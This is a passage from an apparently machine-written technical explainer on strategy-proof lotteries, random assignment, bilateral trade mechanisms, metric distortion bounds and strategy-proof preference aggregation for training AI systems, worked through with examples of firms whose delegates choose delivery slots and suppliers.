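- In last place, it gets Thursday if South was third, which again happens one time in three, and Wednesday otherwise.

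Each place has a probability of 1/4, so North's chance of Monday is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. The same method gives the other probabilities.

| Firms | Lottery | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North and South | Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| East and West | Random serial dictatorship | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| North and South | After swapping | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
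| East and West | After swapping | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

North has a 1/12 chance of Tuesday and would rather have Monday, while East has a 1/12 chance of Monday and would rather have Tuesday. If they swap those chances, both gain. They can also swap North's chance of Thursday for East's chance of Wednesday, and South and West can make the same two swaps. All four firms then have better odds, whatever utilities fit their rankings. A single coin toss can produce these odds. On heads, North gets Monday, South Wednesday, East Tuesday and West Thursday. On tails, North and South trade days, and so do East and West.

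The waste doesn't show in any single draw. South gets Tuesday and West gets Wednesday if the order is North, South, East, West. South gets Thursday and West gets Monday if the order is East, West, North, South. After a draw with the first order, South would refuse to trade Tuesday for West's Wednesday. But before the draw, both would agree to swap slots in both cases. South would then get Wednesday or Monday instead of Tuesday or Thursday, and West would get Tuesday or Thursday instead of Wednesday or Monday.

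Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a lottery *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery gives someone better odds and nobody worse ones in this sense. Manea proves that as the number of different items grows, the share of possible preference combinations for which random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient falls to zero. The result also holds when some items are moderately more popular than others. It covers only how often an improvement exists, and that improvement may be small. When there are many identical copies of each item, as with places at a large school, the inefficiency becomes small.

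### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed a rule called *probabilistic serial* that avoids the waste. It treats each slot as a cake whose portions are probabilities. All delegates start eating at the same time and at the same speed, each from the slot it ranks highest. When a slot is gone, the delegates eating it move to their next choice that still has something left. Each delegate stops after eating the equivalent of one whole slot. The portion of a slot that a delegate has eaten is its chance of getting that slot. The mechanism then draws a complete assignment that matches these chances, which is always possible.

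In the four-firm example, North and South share Monday while East and West share Tuesday, and both slots run out at the same time. North and South then share Wednesday, and East and West share Thursday. This directly produces the improved odds in the table. According to *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026), probabilistic serial has another advantage over random serial dictatorship in that it is envy-free, meaning no participant would prefer another's odds to its own.

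Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with four or more participants, no rule can be both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient while also giving equal odds to participants who rank the items identically. A designer can keep ordinal efficiency and strategy-proofness by fixing the order of the delegates in advance, but the same delegate then always chooses last.

A case with three firms and three slots shows how a lie can pay under probabilistic serial. North and South rank the slots Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, and East ranks them Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday. When everyone is truthful, both rules give North the same odds. Now suppose North's delegate falsely puts Tuesday above Monday:

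| North's report | Rule | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Either rule | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| False | Random serial dictatorship | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| False | Probabilistic serial | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under random serial dictatorship, the lie only moves probability from North's favourite slot to its second choice. Under probabilistic serial, it also reduces North's chance of getting its last choice, because North's delegate eats Tuesday while East is still competing for it, then moves to Monday, which only South has been eating. If Monday is worth 1 to North and Wednesday 0, the lie raises North's expected utility whenever Tuesday is worth more than 0.75. If Tuesday is worth 0.9, for example, expected utility rises from 0.65 to 0.70.

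*Random Matching with Minimums* (2026) notes that probabilistic serial is still weakly strategy-proof. The lie in the table would hurt a firm that valued Tuesday at 0.5. But as with the squared voting rule in the previous section, this property gives little protection against a delegate that knows its firm's utilities.

Mennle and Seuken (2020), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, show which part of strategy-proofness probabilistic serial lacks. Under a strategy-proof rule, as in voting, swapping two neighbouring items in a ranking changes only the chances of getting those two. Under probabilistic serial, the swap can also change the chances of getting items ranked below them, but not above. In the example, swapping Monday and Tuesday changes North's chance of getting Wednesday from 1/3 to 1/4. They also prove that no closely related rule can fix this and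 remain ordinally efficient.

Manea reports that he and Fuhito Kojima proved that truthful reporting is a best strategy under probabilistic serial once each item has enough copies. He also cites a comparison based on New York school data, in which about 50 percent of students got better odds under probabilistic serial and about 6 percent under random serial dictatorship. For the rest, the better mechanism depended on their utilities. These figures favour probabilistic serial for assigning thousands of school places, but they give less reason to use it for four delivery slots with only one copy of each.

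*Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) suggests that the difficulty of computing equilibria may discourage strategic behaviour. In its simulations, total welfare holds up fairly well when participants do behave strategically. But computing an equilibrium requires predicting how all participants will respond to one another. A delegate that already knows the other participants' rankings has an easier problem, and in the small three-firm case it could try every possible report.

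### Why private information blocks some trades

Firms could also buy and sell their slots. Suppose one firm holds the Monday slot and another wants it. The seller's *cost* is the lowest price it would accept, and the buyer's *value* is the highest price it would pay. If they trade, the total gain is the value minus the cost, and the price determines how they split it. Each delegate knows its own firm's cost or value but not the other firm's.

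Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under broad conditions, no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade and no others. The cost and value must be independent of each other, each must be able to fall anywhere within some interval, and the two intervals must overlap. The traders must be risk-neutral. A mechanism then cannot have all four of these properties:

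- Truth is each side's best report on average, given correct beliefs about the other.
- Each side, knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well as if it had stayed away.
- Nobody outside the trade contributes money.
- The item changes hands exactly when the value exceeds the cost.

By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers every equilibrium of every form of haggling.

The reason is that a seller with a low cost can claim a higher one, and a buyer with a high value can claim a lower one, so a truthful mechanism has to leave them enough profit that lying gains them nothing. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. If they traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no trade as zero.

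Under perfect trade, a buyer with value *v* has a probability *v* of trading. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount *d* could submit the same report and get the same deal, plus an extra *d* whenever a trade took place. To make truth at least as attractive, the mechanism must give this second buyer an expected profit at least *vd* higher than the first buyer's. Adding up these steps from a value of zero shows that a buyer with value *v* must expect a profit of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must expect an average of at least 1/6. The two sides together need 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6. An outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6, which matches the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

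The impossibility result depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. But if there is even a small chance of every figure in between, perfect trade is again impossible. Dropping the second property also changes the result. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient mechanisms without subsidies, but a trader that knows its own figure may expect to lose by taking part. Such a mechanism could still suit firms that commit to it before they learn their costs and values.

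### The best rule that is truthful on average

Since perfect trade is impossible, Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for the rule that keeps the first three properties and has the highest average gain. In the uniform case, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, or 84 percent of the gain from perfect trade. The rule blocks only the least valuable trades, and blocking them makes it riskier for a buyer to understate its value or a seller to overstate its cost.

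A simple bargaining game can achieve the same result. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* names 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* names 2*c*/3 + 1/4. For example, a buyer with value 0.9 names about 0.68, a seller with cost 0.3 names 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. Neither names its true figure, but if a mechanism collected the true figures and applied these formulas for both sides, reporting truthfully would be best on average.

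That guarantee requires correct beliefs. If the buyer's delegate learned that the seller's cost was 0.3, it could expect an asking price of 0.45 and name a price just above that, which would save its firm about 0.12. The game also has other equilibria, some of which produce much less trade. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021) observes that the best rule for a given pair of distributions is typically impossible to implement in practice, and is often complex and unintuitive even when someone can compute it.

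### Posted prices

The simplest truthful alternative is a *posted price*. The mechanism sets a price that doesn't depend on the reports, and the firms trade at that price if both agree. A delegate has nothing to gain by refusing a price that benefits its firm or accepting one that doesn't. This holds whatever the delegate believes about the other side, and whether or not its principal is risk-neutral. The principal only needs to tell the delegate whether the posted price is acceptable, not its exact value for the deal.

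Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that make truthful reporting each trader's best choice whatever the other reports. The result assumes that no trader ever loses by taking part and that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. The price may be random, as long as the reports do not affect the draw. The result also has some technical conditions, and Hartline (2026) explains in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that the original proofs cover differentiable rules, rules that do not use chance, and rules that change in arbitrarily fine steps.

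*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a short proof that a posted price can produce every trade made by a truthful rule that uses no randomness and never runs a deficit. Suppose a truthful rule trades when the cost is 0.1 and the value is 0.3, and also when the cost is 0.7 and the value is 0.9. It must then trade when the cost is 0.1 and the value is 0.9, because raising the buyer's value cannot prevent a trade under a truthful rule. The buyer must pay at most 0.3 for this trade, or a buyer with value 0.9 could report 0.3 and pay less. Similarly, the seller must receive at least 0.7, or a seller with cost 0.1 could report 0.7 and receive more. The mechanism would have to cover the difference of at least 0.4, so a rule that never runs a deficit cannot include both of the original trades. More generally, every cost at which such a rule trades must be no higher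 than any value at which it trades, so a single posted price between those costs and values produces all of the rule's trades.

The proof also covers rules that keep some of the buyer's money, so keeping money does not help a rule that doesn't use chance. But Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found that a rule can produce more gains than any posted price if it keeps some of the buyer's money and also allows partial trade, where the buyer may get the item only with some probability. Someone other than the two traders must then receive the money that the rule keeps.

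In the uniform case, a posted price *p* produces an average gain of *p*(1 − *p*)/2. The best price is 1/2, which yields 1/8. The following table compares the rules, including the random-proposer rule, in which a coin toss decides which side makes a final offer:

| Rule | When the firms trade | Average gain | Share of perfect trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trade | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
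| Best rule that is truthful on average | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Random proposer | The other side accepts the offer | 1/8 | 75% |
| Uniformly random price | The drawn price lies between cost and value | 1/12 | 50% |

### When a random price helps

A designer who knows how costs and values are distributed never needs a random price. The expected gain from a random price is the average of the gains from the individual prices, so at least one fixed price does at least as well. In the uniform case, drawing the price at random reduces the gain from 1/8 to 1/12 without improving truthfulness, since a fixed price is already strategy-proof.

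If the designer knows only that the seller's cost and the buyer's value lie between 0 and 1, any fixed price may prevent a worthwhile trade. At a price of 1/2, for example, a seller with cost 0.1 and a buyer with value 0.4 never trade. A uniformly random price gives them a 30 percent chance, because the probability that the price falls between their two figures equals the distance between them. A random price therefore gives every worthwhile trade some chance of happening, but that chance is small when the possible gain is small. A pair that could gain 0.3 gets 0.09 on average, and a pair that could gain 0.1 gets only 0.01.

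*Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) applies this idea to a buyer and seller who trade repeatedly, with the same value and cost each time. The mechanism draws a new random price each round until both sides accept one, then keeps that price. If the gap between value and cost is 0.3, this takes a little over three rounds on average. Smaller gaps take longer but lose less per round, so the expected total loss is about 1 for any gap. This calculation assumes that the traders accept any price that benefits them. However, a buyer's delegate that knows the first accepted price will be permanent has a reason to reject a high price and wait for a lower one. A rule that is strategy-proof for one trade may therefore not be strategy-proof when the outcome affects later trades.

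Between these extremes, a designer may know the distribution for only one side, for example from a seller's past sales. Results for this case usually measure *welfare*, the item's value to whoever ends up with it. *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* (2023) shows that a random price based on one side's distribution can guarantee about 63 percent of the best possible welfare. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) raises this worst-case guarantee to 73.8 percent, and proves that no fixed price can guarantee more even when the designer knows both distributions.

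*On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2023) shows that a fixed price can secure two-thirds of the best possible welfare with only minimal information about the distributions. It also notes that a single sample from the seller's distribution is enough to guarantee some constant share of that welfare.

### Welfare and gains from trade

Welfare guarantees can make a rule look better than it is because they count the value the seller already had. If an item is worth $90 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, a rule that never allows a trade achieves 90 percent of the best possible welfare but none of the $10 gain from trade.

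No fixed price can guarantee any constant share of the gains from trade, even if the designer knows the distributions of the seller's cost and the buyer's value. When most costs are high and most values are low, worthwhile trades are rare and can be spread over the whole range of prices. Any single price produces only the trades where the cost is below it and the value is above it, so as the range widens, the share of the gains captured by even the best price can fall towards zero.

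Lin and colleagues calculate how quickly the guarantee declines as the possible gains shrink relative to the seller's initial value. If the gains are on average as large as that value, the best fixed price secures at least 54 percent of them. The guarantee is 36 percent if they are a tenth as large and 26 percent if they are a hundredth as large. Some conditions on the distributions prevent the worst cases. Hartline cites Preston McAfee's result that if the median cost is no higher than the median value, any price between the two secures at least half of the possible gains.

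### Letting one side propose the price

The *random-proposer rule* does better on gains in the worst case. A coin toss picks either the buyer's or the seller's delegate to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other delegate accepts, they trade at that price.

The delegate that responds does best by accepting any price that benefits its firm, but the one that proposes has a reason to hide its firm's figure. In the uniform case, a buyer with value *v* that offers *p* gains *v* − *p* if the seller accepts, which happens with probability *p*. Its expected profit is *p*(*v* − *p*), which is highest at *p* = *v*/2. A buyer with value 0.8 therefore offers 0.4 and loses every worthwhile trade with a seller whose cost lies between 0.4 and 0.8. For the same reason, a seller with cost *c* asks for (1 + *c*)/2 when it proposes.

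A designer who knows the distributions can collect true figures and calculate the best offers, so that telling the truth is each side's best strategy on average. A mechanism can even make truth the best strategy whatever the other side reports, but then the payments balance only on average. Suppose it is the seller's turn to propose and its cost is 0.2, which leads to a price of 0.6. The buyer pays 0.6 whenever its value is at least that high. To remove the seller's reason to misreport, the mechanism must pay it the highest cost at which the trade would still have happened, which is 2*v* − 1, where *v* is the buyer's value. The seller therefore receives 0.2 if the buyer's value is 0.6 and 1 if the value is 1. When a trade happens, the seller receives 0.6 on average, so the mechanism breaks even in the long run but can lose up to 0.4 on this sale. This is consistent with Hagerty and Rogerson's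 result, which requires payments to balance in every trade.

The rule's worst-case guarantee follows partly from the proposer's power. A trader that can make a final offer gains at least as much as it would under any other mechanism that leaves the other side free to walk away, including the best rule that is truthful on average. Each side proposes half the time, so the random-proposer rule always produces at least half the total gain of that best rule.

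Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, prove that the random-proposer rule secures at least 1/*e*, or about 36.8 percent, of the gains from perfect trade for any pair of distributions. The first such guarantee, published in 2022, was about 12 percent. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, to find distributions for which the rule secures only about 48.2 percent. Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, have since constructed cases where it secures about 43.7 percent. The worst case therefore lies between 36.8 and 43.7 percent.

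For the best rule that is truthful on average, the exact figure is 50 percent, as *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves. The rules therefore compare as follows:

| Rule | What the designer must know | When truth is the best report | Guaranteed share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | Both distributions | Always | No constant share |
| Random proposer | Nothing | Always for the responder, but the proposer shades its offer | At least 36.8% |
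| Best rule that is truthful on average | Both distributions | If beliefs are correct | 50% |

*Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a rule in which the buyer makes an offer subject to a minimum price. Reporting truthfully is always best for the seller, but best only on average for the buyer. The rule secures 74.6 percent of the best possible welfare, slightly more than any fixed price can guarantee.

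The random-proposer rule can guarantee a share of the gains without any information from the designer because the delegates supply that information through their offers. Hartline shows that when the designer knows nothing about the distributions, no rule that has delegates report their true figures and never runs a deficit can guarantee any constant share of the gains. The revelation principle does not help here because the delegates' shading depends on the distributions, and a designer who does not know them cannot build a mechanism that shades the reports on the delegates' behalf.

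The proposer's skill therefore matters, because the guarantees assume that each delegate knows how the other side's figures are distributed and chooses its most profitable offer. In the uniform case, a buyer with value 0.8 that offers 0.4 expects a profit of 0.16. If its delegate wrongly believed that costs were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, it would offer 0.65 and expect to make 0.045, but would actually make about 0.10 on average. Under a posted price, the same mistaken belief would not reduce the buyer's profit.

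## Worst-case calculations of what lotteries cost

The guarantees for bilateral trade are worst-case comparisons between a rule's result and the best possible one. Researchers use the same method to measure how much welfare is lost under strategy-proof voting and allocation rules. They choose a measure of welfare, usually the sum of the participants' utilities or costs, and search all possible preferences for the case in which the rule falls furthest short of what someone who knew everyone's preferences would choose.

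The worst-case ratio covers every case, so a designer can rely on it without knowing anything about the principals, but it predicts ordinary results poorly. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* treats a low ratio more as a sign that a rule does not behave unreasonably than as a description of real elections. The ratio also depends heavily on how researchers measure welfare.

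### A compromise that cannot win

Suppose ten firms must agree on one supplier. Each has a private favourite, which it values at 1 and the other nine firms value at 0. All ten firms value an eleventh supplier, the compromise, at 0.9. Under random dictatorship, one firm gets 1 and the other nine get 0, so total welfare is 1. The compromise would give a total of 9, but it never wins because no truthful delegate names it.

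Before the draw, each firm expects 0.1 and would much rather have 0.9 for certain. But as in the earlier two-firm example, they would need a binding agreement to name the compromise. With *n* firms and a compromise worth *c* to each, the compromise is *nc* times as good as the lottery, so the loss grows with the number of firms.

Other strategy-proof rules do better here because they do not always choose a unanimous favourite. Each private favourite yields a total of 1 and the compromise yields 9, so a rule that chooses the compromise with probability *p* yields 1 + 8*p* on average.

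| Rule | Chance of the compromise | Average total welfare | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Equal chance for every supplier | 1/11 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 2/11 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between a random firm's top two | 1/2 | 5 | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 9 | No |

Although the coin toss between a random firm's top two looks attractive in this example, it would waste half the possible welfare if all ten firms had the same favourite and considered every other supplier worthless. Random dictatorship would waste none in that case.

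### When preferences behave like distances

Much of the research assumes that participants and options are points in a space, and that the distance between a participant and an option measures how bad the option is for that participant. The mechanism receives only each participant's ranking of the options, from nearest to farthest. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) defines a rule's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the expected total distance to the option it chooses and the total distance to the best option. With *n* participants, the distortion is 2*n* − 1 if one fixed participant always decides, and 3 − 2/*n* under random dictatorship, where the participant who decides is picked uniformly at random.

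A single argument gives both bounds. Let *C* be the participants' total distance from the best option, and let *x* be the dictator's distance from it. The dictator chooses an option no farther away than *x*, so that option is at most 2*x* from the best one. This choice adds at most 2*x* to the distance of each of the other *n* − 1 participants and nothing to the dictator's, so the total is at most *C* + 2(*n* − 1)*x*. If the dictator is fixed, *x* can equal *C*, and the ratio can then reach 2*n* − 1. If the dictator is random, *x* averages *C*/*n*, so the ratio is at most 1 + 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, or 3 − 2/*n*.

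An example with five firms reaches both limits. Suppose Alder and Birch are 2 units apart, four firms are at Birch, and the fifth is halfway between the two but slightly closer to Alder. The firms' total distance is 1 to Birch and 9 to Alder. If the fifth firm always decides, it picks Alder, and the total distance is nine times the minimum. If a randomly drawn firm decides, the total distance averages 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 9 = 2.6.

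With 100 principals, the two limits are 199 and 2.98. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026) prove in *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can improve on 2*n* − 1, even if participants report their exact positions. In a sufficiently varied space, every ranking of the options can occur, so the rule must have a dictator by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The proof then places that dictator where the fifth firm was.

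Random dictatorship is also the best strategy-proof lottery for rankings by this measure. If everyone is located at one option, the total distance to that option is zero, so a rule with a finite ratio must select it. With three or more options, Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that the only strategy-proof rules that do so are random dictatorships. Among these, giving every participant an equal chance of being the dictator yields the lowest worst-case ratio. If all positions are known to lie in a plane, a designer might achieve a somewhat lower ratio, but *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) shows that no truthful rule based on rankings can guarantee one below 7/3.

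If all positions lie on a line and only certain points can be chosen, the median rule has a worst-case ratio of 3, the lowest that any truthful rule can guarantee without using randomness. Feldman and colleagues reduce the ratio to 2 with a *spike* rule, which orders the votes along the line and draws one at random, with a higher probability for votes near the middle. No truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2, even when participants report their exact positions.

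Rules that need not be strategy-proof do only moderately better. The best ratio a deterministic rule can guarantee is 3, so random dictatorship slightly beats all deterministic rules, even if participants report honestly under them. The best ratio proved for randomized rules fell quickly in 2026. Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, reached 2.5 by using a maximal lottery half the time and a new rule the other half. Under the new rule, each option's starting score is its share of first-place votes, and every voter steadily takes points from its least preferred surviving option. An option's chance of being chosen depends on its average score during this process. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* has since proved a guarantee of 2.1248, and no rule based on rankings can guarantee less than 2.1126.

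Giving up strategy-proofness could therefore reduce the worst-case cost from nearly 3 times the minimum to about 2.12 times. But the lower figure assumes truthful rankings, and under rules that aren't strategy-proof, an agent can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting.

Random dictatorship does worst when participants only slightly prefer their favourite to the best option for the group. Anshelevich and Postl show that if each participant's distance to its first choice is at most a fraction *α* of the distance to its second, the bound falls to 2 + *α* − 2/*n*. When a five-member committee elects one of its members and each member is its own ideal candidate, *α* is 0 and the expected total distance from the members to the winner is at most 1.6 times the minimum.

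These figures are consistent with the ninefold loss in the ten-firm example because they apply only to distances, and distances could not produce that example. Suppose each firm's shortfall from 1 were its distance from an outcome. Each firm would then be 0.1 from the compromise and 1 from another firm's favourite. But two firms that are each 0.1 from the compromise can be at most 0.2 apart, so neither can be more than 0.2 from the other's favourite. A ratio below 3 is therefore reassuring only where principals who nearly agree on a compromise also find each other's favourites tolerable.

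### Votes and utilities without distances

Measuring welfare by votes avoids assumptions about distance. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) asked how closely strategy-proof lotteries can match the winning scores of familiar voting rules. The option chosen by random dictatorship always has, on average, at least 2/(√*m* + 1) times as many first-place votes as the leading option, where *m* is the number of options. No strategy-proof lottery can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. With 100 options, the guarantee is 18 percent.

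The typical result can be much better than the worst case. In the original supplier vote, Alder and Birch had two first places each and Cedar had one. Random dictatorship picks a supplier with 1.8 first places on average, which is 90 percent of the maximum of two.

A respectable ratio can also mean very little, because a lottery can achieve it while ignoring the reports. Under the *Borda count*, an option gets *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0. Picking an option at random gets, on average, half of the highest possible score. Procaccia proves that, with many options, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee much more.

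*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) instead uses utilities, scaled so that each participant's favourite option is worth 1 and its least favourite 0. In range voting, everyone submits these numbers and the option with the highest total wins. This would maximise welfare if everyone were honest, but delegates have reason to exaggerate.

On this scale, random dictatorship guarantees only a share of the best possible welfare proportional to 1/*m*, and the ten-firm example is close to its worst case. A majority vote on a random pair guarantees even less, a share proportional to 1/*m*², although it did better than random dictatorship in that example. A designer who knows roughly what preferences to expect should therefore calculate how each rule performs for those preferences instead of choosing the rule with the best worst case.

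The best rule in the paper picks any of the *m* options at random three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, it draws a participant at random and picks at random from roughly that participant's top √*m* options. It guarantees a share of 0.37/*m*^(3/4), while no strategy-proof rule based on rankings can guarantee a share that shrinks more slowly than 1/*m*^(2/3). With 100 options, the rule guarantees about 1.2 percent, barely more than the 1 percent guaranteed by ignoring the reports and picking at random.

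With three options and many voters, the guarantees are better. Random dictatorship secures half of the best possible welfare, and the best strategy-proof rule based on rankings secures between 61.6 and 64.1 percent. A rule that uses the numbers on one randomly drawn ballot secures more than 66 percent. This rule must sometimes fail to choose an option that every voter ranks first, because by Hylland's theorem it would otherwise be random dictatorship. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove only that no truthful rule of any kind can guarantee 94 percent, so the best possible guarantee could lie anywhere between 66 and 94 percent.

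The worst-case ratio also depends on how utilities are scaled. If each participant's utilities add up to 1, their favourite of the *m* options may be worth only slightly more than 1/*m*. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that random dictatorship's worst-case ratio then grows in proportion to *m*^1.5, compared with √*m* for the best lottery rule. The paper also gives a rule whose ratio stays close to 3 when preferences are distances and close to √*m* when they are not.

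### Dividing items

When a group divides items, requiring strategy-proofness adds little to the worst-case welfare loss from relying on rankings. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) showed in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* that random serial dictatorship with *n* participants and *n* items achieves, in the worst case, a share of the best possible welfare proportional to 1/√*n*. No rule that is truthful in expectation can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and neither can any rule based on rankings, truthful or not.

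For example, suppose 100 firms all rank 100 delivery slots in the same order. Ten flexible firms value each of the first ten slots at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0, while the other 90 value the first slot at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0. Giving the first ten slots to the flexible firms yields a total value of about 10. Random serial dictatorship gives every firm a 1 percent chance of each slot, which yields an average total of about 1.9, with 1 going to the flexible firms and 0.9 to the others. Because the rankings are identical, they can't be used to identify the flexible firms, so any rule based only on rankings has the same problem.

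### What an average hides

In the example with Alder and Birch 2 units apart, random dictatorship's average cost was 2.6 times the minimum because four draws in five give the minimum cost and one in five gives nine times that. Once the mechanism has drawn a firm, the outcome for the group is the same as if that firm had been a fixed dictator.

The average limits how often very bad draws can occur, because no draw can cost less than the best option. With an average below 3 times the minimum, a draw that costs at least 21 times the minimum can happen at most one time in ten. That may be acceptable for a choice the group repeats every week. If the ten firms with private favourites drew a supplier weekly, each would get its favourite about five times a year, and a given firm would have a 0.4 percent chance of never getting it that year. If they draw only once, for a contract they cannot cancel,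 nine of the ten get nothing.

Random dictatorship also gives every first choice a chance, even an extreme one. If one principal in 100 names an option that the other 99 consider disastrous, that option wins 1 percent of the time. In theory, expected utility accounts for this because principals assign very low numbers to outcomes they dread, but a scale that sets everyone's last choice at 0 removes that information. If two firms each rank a different supplier last, both suppliers score 0, even if one's failure would bankrupt its firm and the other's would only be an inconvenience.

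The designer can exclude unacceptable options in advance without weakening strategy-proofness, provided that the reports do not affect which options are excluded. Letting the delegates decide is riskier, because if the mechanism removed any supplier that most firms ranked last, a delegate could help its favourite by ranking a strong rival last.

Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, note that lotteries over many options, some unacceptable to most voters, are hard to explain and audit. Researchers have therefore looked for lotteries over fewer options. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) shows that an even draw from a short list can still achieve a distortion below 3. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that two options are enough if their probabilities can differ. The improvement on 3 that they prove for all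 cases is very small, but if half the voters share a first choice, the distortion falls to 7/3. No lottery over two options can guarantee less than 7/3 in every election. These rules use the rankings to choose the short list, so they are not strategy-proof.

### Lotteries as shares of power

The main argument for accepting bad draws is that a lottery gives every principal some influence over the decision. Suppose six of ten firms want Alder and four want Birch, and each firm values its own choice at 1 and the other at 0. A majority vote always picks Alder, so if the same split recurs, the four firms never get their way. Random dictatorship picks Birch 40 percent of the time, and average total welfare falls from 6 to 5.2, a modest loss.

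This argument is much weaker in the ten-firm example. Each firm there also gets a tenth of the power, but all ten would give up their shares for the compromise. Equal shares are easiest to defend when the participants' interests conflict and no good compromise exists.

### Training AI systems on many people's preferences

The same trade-off arises when developers train one AI system on the preferences of many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, and training steers the system towards what they prefer. A person who wants to influence the system has a reason to misreport their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that two existing methods for combining preferences are not strategy-proof. In the worst case, one strategic participant can make the result of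 one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing this completely can also reduce welfare. With *k* participants, a strategy-proof training method can achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns a vote into a training problem, so a strategy-proof training method would also be a strategy-proof voting rule. For ten participants the limit is 10 percent, close to the one-ninth that random dictatorship achieved for the ten firms.

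Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. Their method estimates how much each participant values each feature of the system's behaviour, takes the median for each feature, and plans for the least favourable plausible estimate to allow for uncertainty. It is approximately strategy-proof, meaning that a participant can gain only a limited amount by misreporting. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each participant halves the bound on that gain. Adding participants makes the medians more representative, but it can weaken the overall welfare guarantee if each participant supplies too few comparisons.

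The method avoids the 1/*k* limit by assuming that training can adjust every feature independently. This assumption fails if, for example, making a system more cautious also makes it less helpful. The median then has the same weakness as it does for contracts whose terms interact.

### Consensus lotteries

Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons proposed using random dictatorship as a threat to encourage compromise. In a simple version, each delegate names a favourite and a consensus option. If they all name the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the mechanism draws a delegate at random and adopts that delegate's favourite.

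In the ten-firm example, suppose every delegate names the compromise as its consensus option. Each firm then gets 0.9. If one delegate refuses, it triggers the lottery, and its firm's expected payoff falls to 0.1. No delegate gains by refusing, so the compromise is an equilibrium and needs no outside enforcement. Total welfare rises from 1 to 9.

But the same rule has bad equilibria. If two delegates expect each other to refuse, neither can secure the compromise by accepting it alone, and the group gets the lottery. A single firm that values the compromise at less than 0.1 can also block it for everyone. Blocking becomes more likely as the group grows. If each of 100 principals independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing, they would all agree only 37 percent of the time. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) develops two more elaborate rules,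 MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and simulates their effects on welfare, voter satisfaction and the amount of randomness.

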